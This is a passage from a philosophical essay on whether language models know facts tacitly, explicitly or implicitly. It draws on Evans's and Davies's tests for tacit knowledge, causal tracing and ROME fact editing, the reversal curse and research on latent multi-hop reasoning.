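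Chomsky needed a notion between merely conforming to a grammar and being able to state it, on which one grammar could be the native speaker's own. Quine accepted that speakers could conform to rules unconsciously, as falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies. He also agreed that speakers must have some general habit of building sentences, because there are too many to learn one at a time. But he found it obscure to claim that a speaker unconsciously favours one grammar over another that allows the same sentences.

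Suppose one grammar divides "Mary saw Tom" into "Mary" and "saw Tom", and another divides it into "Mary saw" and "Tom". Quine pointed out that asking native speakers which division is real wouldn't help, because we don't understand the question ourselves while we are still looking for a test of what makes a division real. He wanted evidence from what speakers are disposed to do in observable circumstances, beyond accepting and rejecting sentences, such as being willing to transform sentences in some ways and not in others.

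Chomsky replied that linguistics is no worse off than physics, where more than one theory can always fit the data. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that this kind of reply succeeded, but argues that it did not. Either way, Quine's demand for evidence is reasonable, and the philosopher Gareth Evans tried to meet it in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981).

### Ten names and ten predicates

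Evans used a language small enough to describe completely. It has ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name a stands for John and b for Harry. F means "is bald" and G means "is happy", so Fa means that John is bald.

One theory of this language is a list of 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The axiom for Fa is "Fa is true if and only if John is bald". A second theory, the word theory, has only 21 axioms:

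- ten for the names, such as "a stands for John"
- ten for the predicates, such as "F is true of bald things"
- one for combining them: a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of what its name stands for

The word theory also implies that Fa is true if and only if John is bald, but it needs three axioms to do so. The two theories give the same truth conditions for all 100 sentences, so we can't choose between them by asking a speaker what the sentences mean.

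Evans held that the word theory and the list make different claims about causes. If the word theory describes a speaker, a single state helps to explain her understanding of all ten sentences about John, whereas if the list describes her, ten separate states do. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, explains that Evans took these states to be dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and that a good theory has to match the causal structure of the physical states behind them, presumably brain states.

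Nobody could observe that structure in a brain in 1981, but Evans thought that learning and loss would provide evidence of it. Suppose we teach someone the ten sentences about John and the nine other sentences about baldness, so that she has met every word. She will understand the remaining 81 sentences without further teaching if the word theory describes her, but none of them if the list does.

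Suppose a speaker of the whole language has a small stroke. If the word theory describes her, she might forget what *a* stands for and lose ten sentences at once while keeping the other 90. If the list describes her, there is no reason why she should lose those ten sentences together.

Martin Davies added evidence from revision, because evidence from learning and loss doesn't separate every pair of theories. A third theory drops the combining axiom and builds the rule for combining names and predicates into each predicate's axiom. Its axiom for F is "a sentence made of F and a name is true if and only if what the name stands for is bald". This theory has 20 axioms, and a speaker it describes would also learn and lose whole words.

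Suppose, though, that the community starts to use these sentences about the past, so that Fa means that John used to be bald. A speaker with a combining axiom can change that axiom after hearing a few sentences about baldness, and she will then understand that Gb now means that Harry used to be happy. A speaker with the 20 axioms has to revise each of the ten predicates, and she learns nothing about G from the sentences about baldness.

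These tests can mislead. A speaker might store a list in which the ten sentences about John lie next to each other in the brain, so that one stroke destroys them all. She might also have a learning routine that takes sentences apart and writes new entries into the list. After hearing a new name in one sentence, she would have ten new entries, and we would wrongly credit her with the word theory unless a later injury removed one entry and left the other nine. The common cause makes the word theory true of her, and learning, loss and revision are only signs of it. Still, people can observe these signs, which is what Quine had asked for.

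Evans didn't think that a speaker believes the axioms, because he held that a belief has to be available for many different projects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of Susie, who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. She might refuse to eat it, warn her friends or serve it to her enemies. If she thought that small doses would make her immune, she might take a spoonful every day. A laboratory rat that has learned to avoid the soup just avoids it. The state behind a speaker's grasp of the word "a" is more like the rat's, because it does nothing except help her understand sentences.

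### Davies's three conditions

In 1990 Davies turned this idea into a test for neural networks. The test was meant to identify tacit knowledge of a rule, which is stronger than conformity to the rule but weaker than an explicit representation of it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains Davies's conditions with a small network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin".

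Suppose that the network has learned to complete six prompts correctly. Three are about the Eiffel Tower: "The Eiffel Tower is in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" and "The city with the Eiffel Tower is". The other three replace the Eiffel Tower with the Brandenburg Gate. The network therefore conforms to the rule that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

Davies's first condition, semantic description, is that the system's inputs and outputs must represent something. The network meets this condition because its prompts are about landmarks and its outputs are names of cities. A planet fails because neither its position at one time nor its position a month later represents anything. A rubber band also fails, because its length doesn't represent anything.

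The main condition for tacit knowledge is causal systematicity. If several input-output pairs share a pattern of meaning, the same mechanism must produce the output in each. Davies asked whether there is "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor". This wording is too broad because it would include the power supply, which is a common factor in everything the network does. Budding therefore adds that the mechanism should not contribute to other kinds of answers.

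The third condition, syntactic structure, requires inputs that belong together in meaning to share a physical property that determines how the system processes them. The network would meet this condition if one of its input units were active whenever a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower. Davies required this because a mechanism can't respond to meaning directly. For one mechanism to handle every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, something physical about those prompts has to trigger it.

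Two networks can give the same six answers but differ in causal systematicity. The shared network has two units between its inputs and outputs, one for each landmark. All three Eiffel Tower prompts activate the Eiffel Tower unit, which activates "Paris". The memorising network has six units between its inputs and outputs, one for each prompt, each with its own connection to a city.

If we disconnect the Eiffel Tower unit in the shared network from "Paris" and connect it to "Berlin", all three prompts about the tower give "Berlin", and the prompts about the gate are unaffected. If we redirect the memorising network's unit for "The Eiffel Tower is in" the same way, that prompt gives "Berlin", but asking which city to visit to see the tower still gives "Paris". By Davies's test, the shared network tacitly knows where the Eiffel Tower is, and the memorising network merely conforms to the rule.

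An intervention of this kind does the same job as the stroke in Evans's example, but we can choose exactly where to intervene. It also reveals more than a well-chosen test case would. Budding describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs and might rely on either pointed ears or slit pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would show which rule fits the network's behaviour better, but not whether any one part of the network handles ears.

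### Why Davies thought networks would fail

Davies didn't think ordinary neural networks could pass the test for tacit knowledge, because their storage is distributed. Paul Smolensky had pointed out in 1988 that distributed patterns change with context.

Smolensky's example was coffee. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee in it leaves a pattern that stands for coffee, but it includes units for a hot brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves a pattern for dry grounds. The coffee patterns have a family resemblance, but no single unit need be active in all of them.

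In a conventional program, the symbol for coffee is the same string wherever it occurs. Davies argued that without anything like this, a network fails the third condition and so isn't causally systematic. If the inputs about coffee don't all share some physical property, nothing can reliably trigger a common mechanism, so the network doesn't tacitly know any rule about coffee.

Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objected that this puts distributed networks in the same group as look-up tables. The grouping does seem wrong, because the two fail Davies's test for different reasons. A table fails because its answers have too little in common, whereas the small network that stored two patients' wards in two weights fails because any mechanism it has for Ahmed is also a mechanism for Bell.

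### Whether nearby patterns are enough

Budding argues that Davies's third condition is too strict for language models. These models compute vectors, lists of numbers that can be treated as positions in a space, and words with similar meanings tend to have vectors that lie close together. She proposes that inputs with similar meanings need only have nearby vectors. The model can then detect the similarity and process the inputs in a similar way, even though no two vectors are identical.

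In one respect, she concedes more to Davies than she has to. A language model first looks up each text token's vector in a table, and a given token gets the same vector every time. At that stage, the word is as constant as a symbol in a conventional program. Context changes the pattern in the layers after that. But this constancy only partly answers Davies, because "Tower" also occurs in "Tower of London", and people can mention the Eiffel Tower without using its name. The model has to bring the mentions of the Eiffel Tower together in later layers, where Davies's objection does apply.

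Is nearness enough for a common cause there? Suppose that each prompt has become a vector of just two numbers:

| Prompt | Eiffel Tower | Brandenburg Gate |
|---|---|---|
| "… is in" | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| "To see …, go to" | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| "The city with … is" | (1.0, 0.3) | (0.3, 1.0) |

The vectors for each landmark are close together and far from those for other landmarks, so the inputs meet Budding's condition. The comparing network has one unit that switches on when the first number is larger than the second and activates "Paris", and another that switches on when the second number is larger and activates "Berlin". The matching network stores all six vectors, each with a city, and outputs the city of the stored vector closest to the input.

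Both networks complete the six prompts correctly. They also complete a new prompt, "Tourists photograph the Eiffel Tower in", correctly if its vector is (0.85, 0.25). In the matching network, the closest stored vector is (0.8, 0.2), which is paired with the city Paris.

Now we try to change the city each network gives for the tower. When we connect the first unit of the comparing network to "Berlin", all four prompts about the tower give "Berlin". When we change the city stored with (0.8, 0.2) in the matching network to "Berlin", that prompt and the new one give "Berlin", but the other two still give "Paris". Both networks receive the same inputs, but only the comparing network has a common mechanism, so the nearness of the inputs is not sufficient for one.

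Two inputs don't need to have nearby vectors to be treated alike. A unit that reads only the first number treats (1, 0) and (1, 50) alike, though they are far apart. Inputs with nearby vectors may also need different outputs. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous monuments that people write about in similar ways, so a model may well give them similar vectors, but it still has to match them to different cities.

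In the example, no two of the tower's vectors are identical, but in all of them the first number is larger than the second. This is a physical property that a very simple mechanism can respond to. Davies was therefore wrong if he thought that varying patterns can't share a property that sets off a common mechanism. Whether a shared property does set one off depends on what the rest of the network responds to.

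If so, the third condition adds little to the second, because inputs that all set off one mechanism must share whatever sets it off. It also weakens a larger argument Davies based on the third condition, that if human thought is causally systematic, its inputs must have syntactic structure, which supports Fodor's language of thought. Schröder replied that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak for that conclusion. Having a larger first number counts as a syntactic property in Davies's sense, but it is very different from being a sentence with parts.

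Besides nearness, Budding has stronger evidence from experiments that edit facts inside language models, where the change often carries over to paraphrases. Such results should be read with caution, because an edit to the matching network also carried over to one prompt that the network had never stored. An edit shows the kind of mechanism Davies had in mind only if it reaches all the paraphrases and leaves other facts unchanged.

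### Davies's category and Dennett's

Dennett's tacit category is broader than Davies's. The memorising network acts on the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without consulting a token of that fact, so it seems to hold the fact tacitly in Dennett's sense, but Davies would deny that the network tacitly knows it.

The calculator is a less obvious case. Its digits stand for numbers, so it meets the condition of semantic description. In the middle column, gate 5 produces the carry in 2 + 2, 3 + 3 and 3 + 1, so these sums share a mechanism for carrying from that column. But each column has its own circuit, and no single mechanism handles carrying in general. By Davies's test, the calculator would tacitly know a separate carrying rule for each column.

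Some early electronic calculators saved parts by using a single adding circuit, which dealt with the columns one after another and stored the carry in between. Such a machine does have one mechanism for carrying. It gives the same answers as a device with a separate circuit for each column until something breaks. If the connection from gate 4 to gate 5 fails in the middle column of the device with separate circuits, it gives 0 for 3 + 1 but still gives 8 for 6 + 2, because that sum needs the connection only in the next column to the left. If the same connection fails in the machine with a single circuit, it gives 0 for both sums.

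Dennett would say that both machines tacitly represent the rules of arithmetic. Davies's account lets us say that only the machine with a single circuit tacitly knows a general rule for carrying, which is a more informative description for anyone who has to repair it.

| System and rule | Dennett | Davies |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising network: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | Tacit | Conformity only |
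| Shared network: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | Tacit | Tacit |
| Calculator with a circuit for each column: carrying in general | Tacit | Conformity only |
| Calculator with a single circuit: carrying in general | Tacit | Tacit |

Davies's account also distinguishes the chip with a separate circuit for each rule from a rubber band, which Dennett's definition couldn't do. If a chip in the hospital had one circuit that refused every order matching a recorded allergy, that circuit would be the common cause of all those refusals, and the orders and refusals mean something. The chip would therefore meet Davies's conditions, but the rubber band fails the first one.

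Ramsey's worry that any mechanism behind a capacity would count as tacit representation also loses its force here, because the memorising network has a mechanism that produces the right answers and still fails Davies's test. However, Davies requires only the inputs and outputs to have a meaning, not the common mechanism between them. Ramsey could therefore accept everything Davies says about the shared network and still deny that its Eiffel Tower unit is a representation.

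Budding herself mostly uses "tacit" in a third way, for rules that an observer has to work to uncover. In this sense, knowledge could stop being tacit because researchers got better tools, even if the system hadn't changed. For Dennett and Davies, whether knowledge is tacit depends only on how the system works.

Davies and Dennett also differ about what a system can hold tacitly. Davies's conditions apply to rules that connect inputs with outputs. The lift with a separate weekend program could meet them for the rule "at weekends, stay where you last stopped", since the same relay makes it do so on every weekend trip. But Dennett said that the lift tacitly represents that it is the weekend. This is a temporary fact, and it is not obvious how Davies's conditions could apply to it.

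## Where a language model's knowledge of a fact falls

The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can be in a language model's prompt, activations or weights. The user may have typed it into the prompt, which is the text that the model continues. The activations may carry it while the model works on a question. The weights must carry it in some form, because most models answer "Paris" when the prompt contains only the question of where the tower is. The fact easily meets Dennett's conditions for explicit representation in the prompt, but researchers disagree about whether it meets them in the weights.

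### Text in the prompt

Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The first sentence is a string of text tokens in the computer's memory, so it is a physical object with parts, and it has a meaning in English. The model can also access it through attention. In each layer of a typical language model, an attention step lets the activations at each token draw on the activations at earlier ones. When the model answers, these steps can bring forward information from "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris".

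A language model's layers process the prompt, whereas Cummins's chess program never opened the file that contained its instructions. If we replace "Paris" with "Madrid" in the prompt and ask where the tower is according to the text, a good model answers "Madrid". Editing one word changes one fact, as editing one row did in the hospital's allergy table.

A model may still fail to combine facts that are all in its prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences, in which three give people's birth years, three say that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last asks a question. To answer, the model has to follow one link and then look up one year. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, answered about 50% correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of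 that small advantage.

Stronger models do much better. In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt published *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, which includes a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on chains of look-ups in tables. The prompt contained the tables, and the model had to answer at once, without writing out any steps. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model got every chain of two or three look-ups right, and more than three quarters of the chains of four. The smaller models also had explicit tokens of everything they needed, so they lacked the ability to draw the inference.

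### Activations

A model's activations last only while it is processing a text, and they carry no information about the Eiffel Tower when nobody is asking about it. A fact that the model learned in training can therefore be explicit in the activations only temporarily.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the point at which such a fact appears. They used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

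1. In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the second run, they add random noise to the numbers that stand for "Space Needle". The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the third run, they add the same noise but put back one saved piece of the first run, such as the activations at one text token in one layer. They then measure how much of the lost probability returns.

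Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activations at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in this case) recovered 8.7 of those points. The researchers also tested each layer's attention step separately from its feed-forward step, which processes each token's activations independently. At the last token of the subject, restoring a feed-forward step's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

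This result could also arise if the restored activations only identified the subject as the Space Needle and the city came in somewhere else. To test this, Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward steps at that text token in their noisy state and repeated the experiment. Restoring the activations in the lowest layers now did nothing, but restoring them in higher layers helped almost as much as before. This suggests that the low layers carry the subject's identity, feed-forward steps in the middle layers add facts about it, and attention copies the needed information to the end of the prompt.

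If the Eiffel Tower example works the same way, the activations at "Tower" carry the tower's location after the middle layers. These activations are physically present, and later layers use them. But they presumably also carry the tower's height, its engineer and much else. The location would be explicit by Steiner's test if a distinct feature stood for "in Paris" and later layers used it. The position in the text would then mark the subject and the feature would give the city, rather like a row in the allergy table. Causal tracing can't show whether there is such a feature or whether later layers use it, because it restores all the activations at a position together.

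The end of the prompt is an easier case. In the last layers, the activations there represent the token that should come next, and the final step uses them to compute the next-token probabilities. "Paris" is therefore explicit there, although it is only the answer and not the whole fact.

### Feed-forward layers as a memory

Only a language model's weights remain between questions. Unlike the two weights in the network that stored patients' wards, some weights in a larger network might serve only one fact, as they seem to on one account of feed-forward steps.

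*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out that a feed-forward step has the form of a memory with keys and values. Its weights form two lists of vectors, the keys k₁, k₂, … and the values v₁, v₂, …. If x is the vector of activations at a text token, the step does two calculations:

- It computes how well x matches each key: mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ). The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and f is a simple function that, in the usual version, replaces negative numbers with zero.
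- It outputs the values in proportion to the matches: m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + ….

The paper conjectures that each key responds to certain patterns in the text and that its value favours the words that tend to follow them. In the simplest case, one key would match "Eiffel Tower" and its value would favour "Paris". This would closely resemble the small memory that engineers could use instead of an adding circuit. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the values with features that researchers extract by training a separate network to split activations into meaningful parts, and concludes that the values are nearly as interpretable.

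Meng and colleagues also treated the feed-forward step as a memory, but they did not give each fact its own line. For them, the key is the whole pattern of matches m₁, m₂, …, and the second set of weights turns that pattern into a value. A toy version shows why this matters. Suppose the pattern for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the pattern for the Brandenburg Gate is (0.6, 0.8). The second set of weights gives each city a score:

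| City | First weight | Second weight | Score for the tower | Score for the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | −0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Berlin | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Madrid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the prompt is about the gate, for example, the score for Paris is (1 × 0.6) + (−0.75 × 0.8) = 0. The weight −0.75 has no effect on the tower's score and is there only to bring the gate's score for Paris down to 0. The record of the tower's city therefore depends on what else the network has stored, which makes this a mild case of superposed storage.

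To make the model place the tower in Madrid, we could lower the first weight for Paris from 1 to 0 and raise the first weight for Madrid from 0 to 1. The tower would then score 1 for Madrid and 0 for Paris. But the gate's pattern overlaps with the tower's, so the gate would now score 0.6 for Madrid.

The editing method that Meng and colleagues designed, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, corrects for the overlap. If W is the table of weights, k the pattern for the subject and v the value we want for it, the new table is

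W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

C is a table that summarises how much the stored patterns overlap. In the toy case, C⁻¹k is (1, −0.75). The method adds this pair to Madrid's weights, subtracts it from Paris's and leaves Berlin's alone. The tower then scores 1 for Madrid, and the gate still scores 1 for Berlin and 0 for everything else. "Rank-one" means that every row changes by a multiple of the same list of numbers.

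In a real model, the researchers get k by averaging the pattern for "Eiffel Tower" over several short random texts that end with the name, and they estimate C from Wikipedia. They find v by searching for activations that make the model predict "Madrid" without changing its predictions about what kind of thing the tower is. A real layer holds so many patterns that the correction reduces the side effects but does not remove them.

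In a test of 7,500 false statements on GPT-2 XL, the method almost always made the false answer more probable than the true one, and the change carried over to 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Fine-tuning one layer also inserted the false answers, but it reduced that figure to 40.4%. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but it still described Robert Millikan as a physicist.

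### Whether an edit finds where the fact was

The edits looked like good evidence that certain weights store certain facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and measured how well ROME could change each one in different layers.

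Tracing where a fact is stored did not predict where editing it would work. At layer 6, where the editing method normally changes this model, the correlation between the strength of the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Edits worked almost perfectly in every layer tested except the last, even for facts that tracing had placed in a different layer. Meng and colleagues had found that the best layers for editing matched those identified by tracing, but they compared averages over many facts, and the match disappeared for single facts.

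So a successful edit shows that the edited weights affect the model's answer, but not that they stored the fact. In the hospital example, a programmer could make the prescribing program accept penicillin for patient 17 by adding an exception to the code, without changing the allergy table.

Edited models also handle the consequences of a changed fact poorly. Budding reports one encouraging case, in which a model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Berlin wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. But in 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues systematically tested edited models on questions that depend on the edited fact. For example, a model edited to give the United Kingdom a new prime minister should also change its answer about whom the British prime minister is married to. The models repeated the new facts well but failed badly on such questions. Meng and colleagues had themselves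 noted that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.

Editing methods still relied on the same basic picture in 2026. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) says that mainstream methods change the second set of weights in early feed-forward steps and use the activations at the subject's last text token as the key. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. But *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) explains that MEMIT disturbs unrelated behaviour more with each further round of editing, and the model eventually forgets much of what it had learned.

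More recent work suggests that the edits may not replace the old fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT succeed by making the model's attention steps draw too heavily on what the edit has inserted, while the old association remains underneath. In support, it reports that a mask that switches off a small part of the edited model, trained on a few edits, brought back the original answers for facts it had not been trained on. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), researchers undid a model's edits by a calculation on the edited weights.

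If a single mask undoes edits to unrelated facts, the edits share a mechanism that isn't specific to the Eiffel Tower. That weakens Budding's use of ROME as evidence of tacit knowledge, because the model's responses to paraphrases might reflect an edited fact through a mechanism that the editing created. Those responses would then be little evidence of how training had stored the original fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* leaves open whether the key–value account is right about where training stores facts.

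Whether the weights meet Dennett's conditions therefore depends on how locally they store a fact. If one key and one value stored only the location of the Eiffel Tower, the value would be a token, matching against the key would be a fairly good reading mechanism, and the location would be as explicit as a line in a memory chip. If the location is spread over thousands of weights that also store other facts, it is no more explicit than the patients' wards were. Evidence since 2023 makes distributed storage more likely for most facts, though nobody has shown that it holds for all of them.

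### Facts that a model can state, and facts that it can't

If a model's weights don't explicitly represent the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the fact is potentially explicit before anyone asks about it. A question about the tower makes the model produce a token of "Paris", first in its activations and then in its output. But whether a model can state a fact depends a great deal on how people ask.

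Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished encoding a fact from knowing it. A model counted as having encoded a fact if it could usually complete the original passage, or answer a question placed directly after it. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could usually answer four questions without the passage, including two that asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a direct question could ask where the band Oasis played their first gig, and a reverse question could ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

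The strongest models tested, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking, that is, without writing intermediate text before the answer. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

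Encoding in this sense is also a kind of potential explicitness, since the model can produce the fact from one particular starting text. So a fact can be derivable from one prompt but not another. The Prolog program with its rules in the wrong order had a similar problem.

Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they had not encoded. This is surprising, because a question about a band's first gig doesn't take several steps to answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons in *Thinking to Recall*. One is that thinking gives the model more computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This raised the share of correct answers from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.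 The other reason is that models write down related facts, which make the right answer easier to retrieve. Giving a model a short list of these facts, with thinking switched off, produced most of the benefit. When the related facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false.

Some facts seem to be present in a model even though it fails to give them in its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each of about 1,700 questions, they had a model generate 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured how often a correct answer scored above a wrong one, using three kinds of score: how likely the model is to produce the answer, how likely it is to call the answer true, and the output of a probe. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input,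 and they trained it on other questions.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2, a model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, so there were eight ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, its judgements of truth did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

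On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the model's own outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Meta's Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

These facts are potentially explicit if the probe counts as part of the system. Gekhman and colleagues built such a system, which generated 1,000 candidate answers and let the probe choose, and it raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer to the candidates by hand, accuracy reached 32.0%. The model by itself practically never generates these answers. The probe reads activations that exist only after someone has supplied "Volvo Buses" as a candidate, and the information in them is closer to "this answer is right" than to the fact about the bus.

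That information might be explicit in the activations, but only if some part of the model reads it. Otherwise it is like the allergy row in the billing notes. The models do seem to use some of the information, because in every test they were better at judging answers than at ranking them by the probability of generating each one. The three models are small by the standards of 2026, so the size of the gap may be different in the largest models.

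### Consequences that a model doesn't draw

The implicit category is straightforward to apply to the prompt. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" implies that Paris contains the Eiffel Tower, and a good model with the first statement in its prompt can generate the second. Whether the category applies to the weights depends on whether they explicitly store anything from which other facts could follow.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that models can do very badly with such consequences. They invented facts about fictitious people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and trained GPT-3 further on 30 paraphrases of each, all with the name and the description in the same order. When asked who fitted a description, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time if the training text had put the description first, but almost never if it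 had put the name first. In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Models had no such trouble when the fact was in the prompt.

The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the child 33% of the time. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

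A test of this kind needs a reversed sentence that follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always produce one. For example, a model that answers "the Louvre" when asked what is in Paris hasn't made a mistake about the Eiffel Tower.

The toy memory suggests why models fail to recall a fact in reverse. Its weights turn the pattern for the tower into a score for a city, but nothing in it turns a city into a landmark. To work in both directions, it would need a second set of weights.

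If the weights explicitly stored that Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", then for a model that can't produce it, the reverse would be implicit but not potentially explicit, like the route in the Prolog program. If the weights store nothing explicitly, the reverse isn't implicit either, and the model has only acquired a skill that works in one direction. The model's failure to produce the reverse fits the second description better, but it is weak evidence, because explicitly stored information can also be hard to look up in one direction. A printed phone book explicitly records whose number is whose, but someone who has only the number has to go through it line by line.

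Researchers have since found ways to train models that pass the test, and the results support separate storage. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) confirmed that ordinary training still leaves accuracy on reversals near 0%. Training models to fill in hidden words raised accuracy on Berglund's celebrities to 45.0% for one kind of model and 86.4% for another. This worked only if the model sometimes had to predict the first item from the second, and accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the first item.

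They also compared the activations for a fact and its reverse, and found them about as different as those for separate facts. Using a simple classifier, they found no consistent step that leads from a fact to its reverse, although a more complicated one might exist. The model seems to store each direction separately. However, *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that extra training data can be enough to overcome the problem.

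The gap between direct and reversed questions is now much smaller in the strongest models. In the Wikipedia test, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Thinking reduced this 9-point gap to 2. Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models recognise answers that they can't produce. But Calderon and colleagues could not control what their models had read. Both directions of a well-known fact may well appear in the training data, and a model that learned each separately would do well without inferring one from the other.

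A model can also answer a two-step question without using both facts. If we ask which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, the model may have seen "Eiffel Tower" and "Seine" together so often that it can answer without using the fact that the tower is in Paris. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided such shortcuts by training GPT-4o and a smaller model on invented facts. The models answered two-step questions well if they could write out the first step. When they had to answer immediately, they failed to combine two invented facts but sometimes combined an invented fact with a real one.

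Greenblatt's post tested facts that models already know, in combinations that nobody is likely to have written down, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Models had to answer without any written reasoning. These were the results:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
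| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%. For the two newer models, the prompt ended with the numbers 1 to 300, which gave the models more room to compute. This raised Gemini's score on two-step questions from 46% to 60%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It surveys studies of what happens inside models, which found that a model often retrieves the middle item, 86 in Tesla's case, but that its later layers fail to use it. If the model writes the number down, it becomes text in the prompt, which every layer can read. The answer to a two-step question is therefore potentially explicit for a model that is allowed to write out its steps. If the model must answer immediately, whether the answer is potentially explicit depends on the model and the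 question.

### Verdicts

| Test | Text in the prompt | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Yes | "Paris" is explicit when the answer is due. At "Tower" there are two readings: the location is explicit if later layers use a distinct feature for it, and otherwise not | Two readings: explicit if some weights serve only this fact, and otherwise not. The evidence since 2023 favours "not" |
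| Potentially explicit | Yes, for consequences that the model can work out, such as reversals | Two readings for hidden facts: yes if the probe is part of the system, and mostly no for the model alone | Yes, if the weights don't already hold the fact explicitly and the model can state it. Some facts need the right prompt or written thinking |
| Implicit | Yes, for everything that the text implies | Only for what follows from something explicit there | Two readings: reversals and two-step consequences are implicit if the weights hold the facts explicitly, and otherwise not |
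| Tacit | No, because the model consults a token | No, because activations are what the model works on | Two readings: yes in Dennett's sense if the fact isn't explicit, but in Davies's sense only if one mechanism handles all the questions about where the tower is |

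## Where a language model's policy falls

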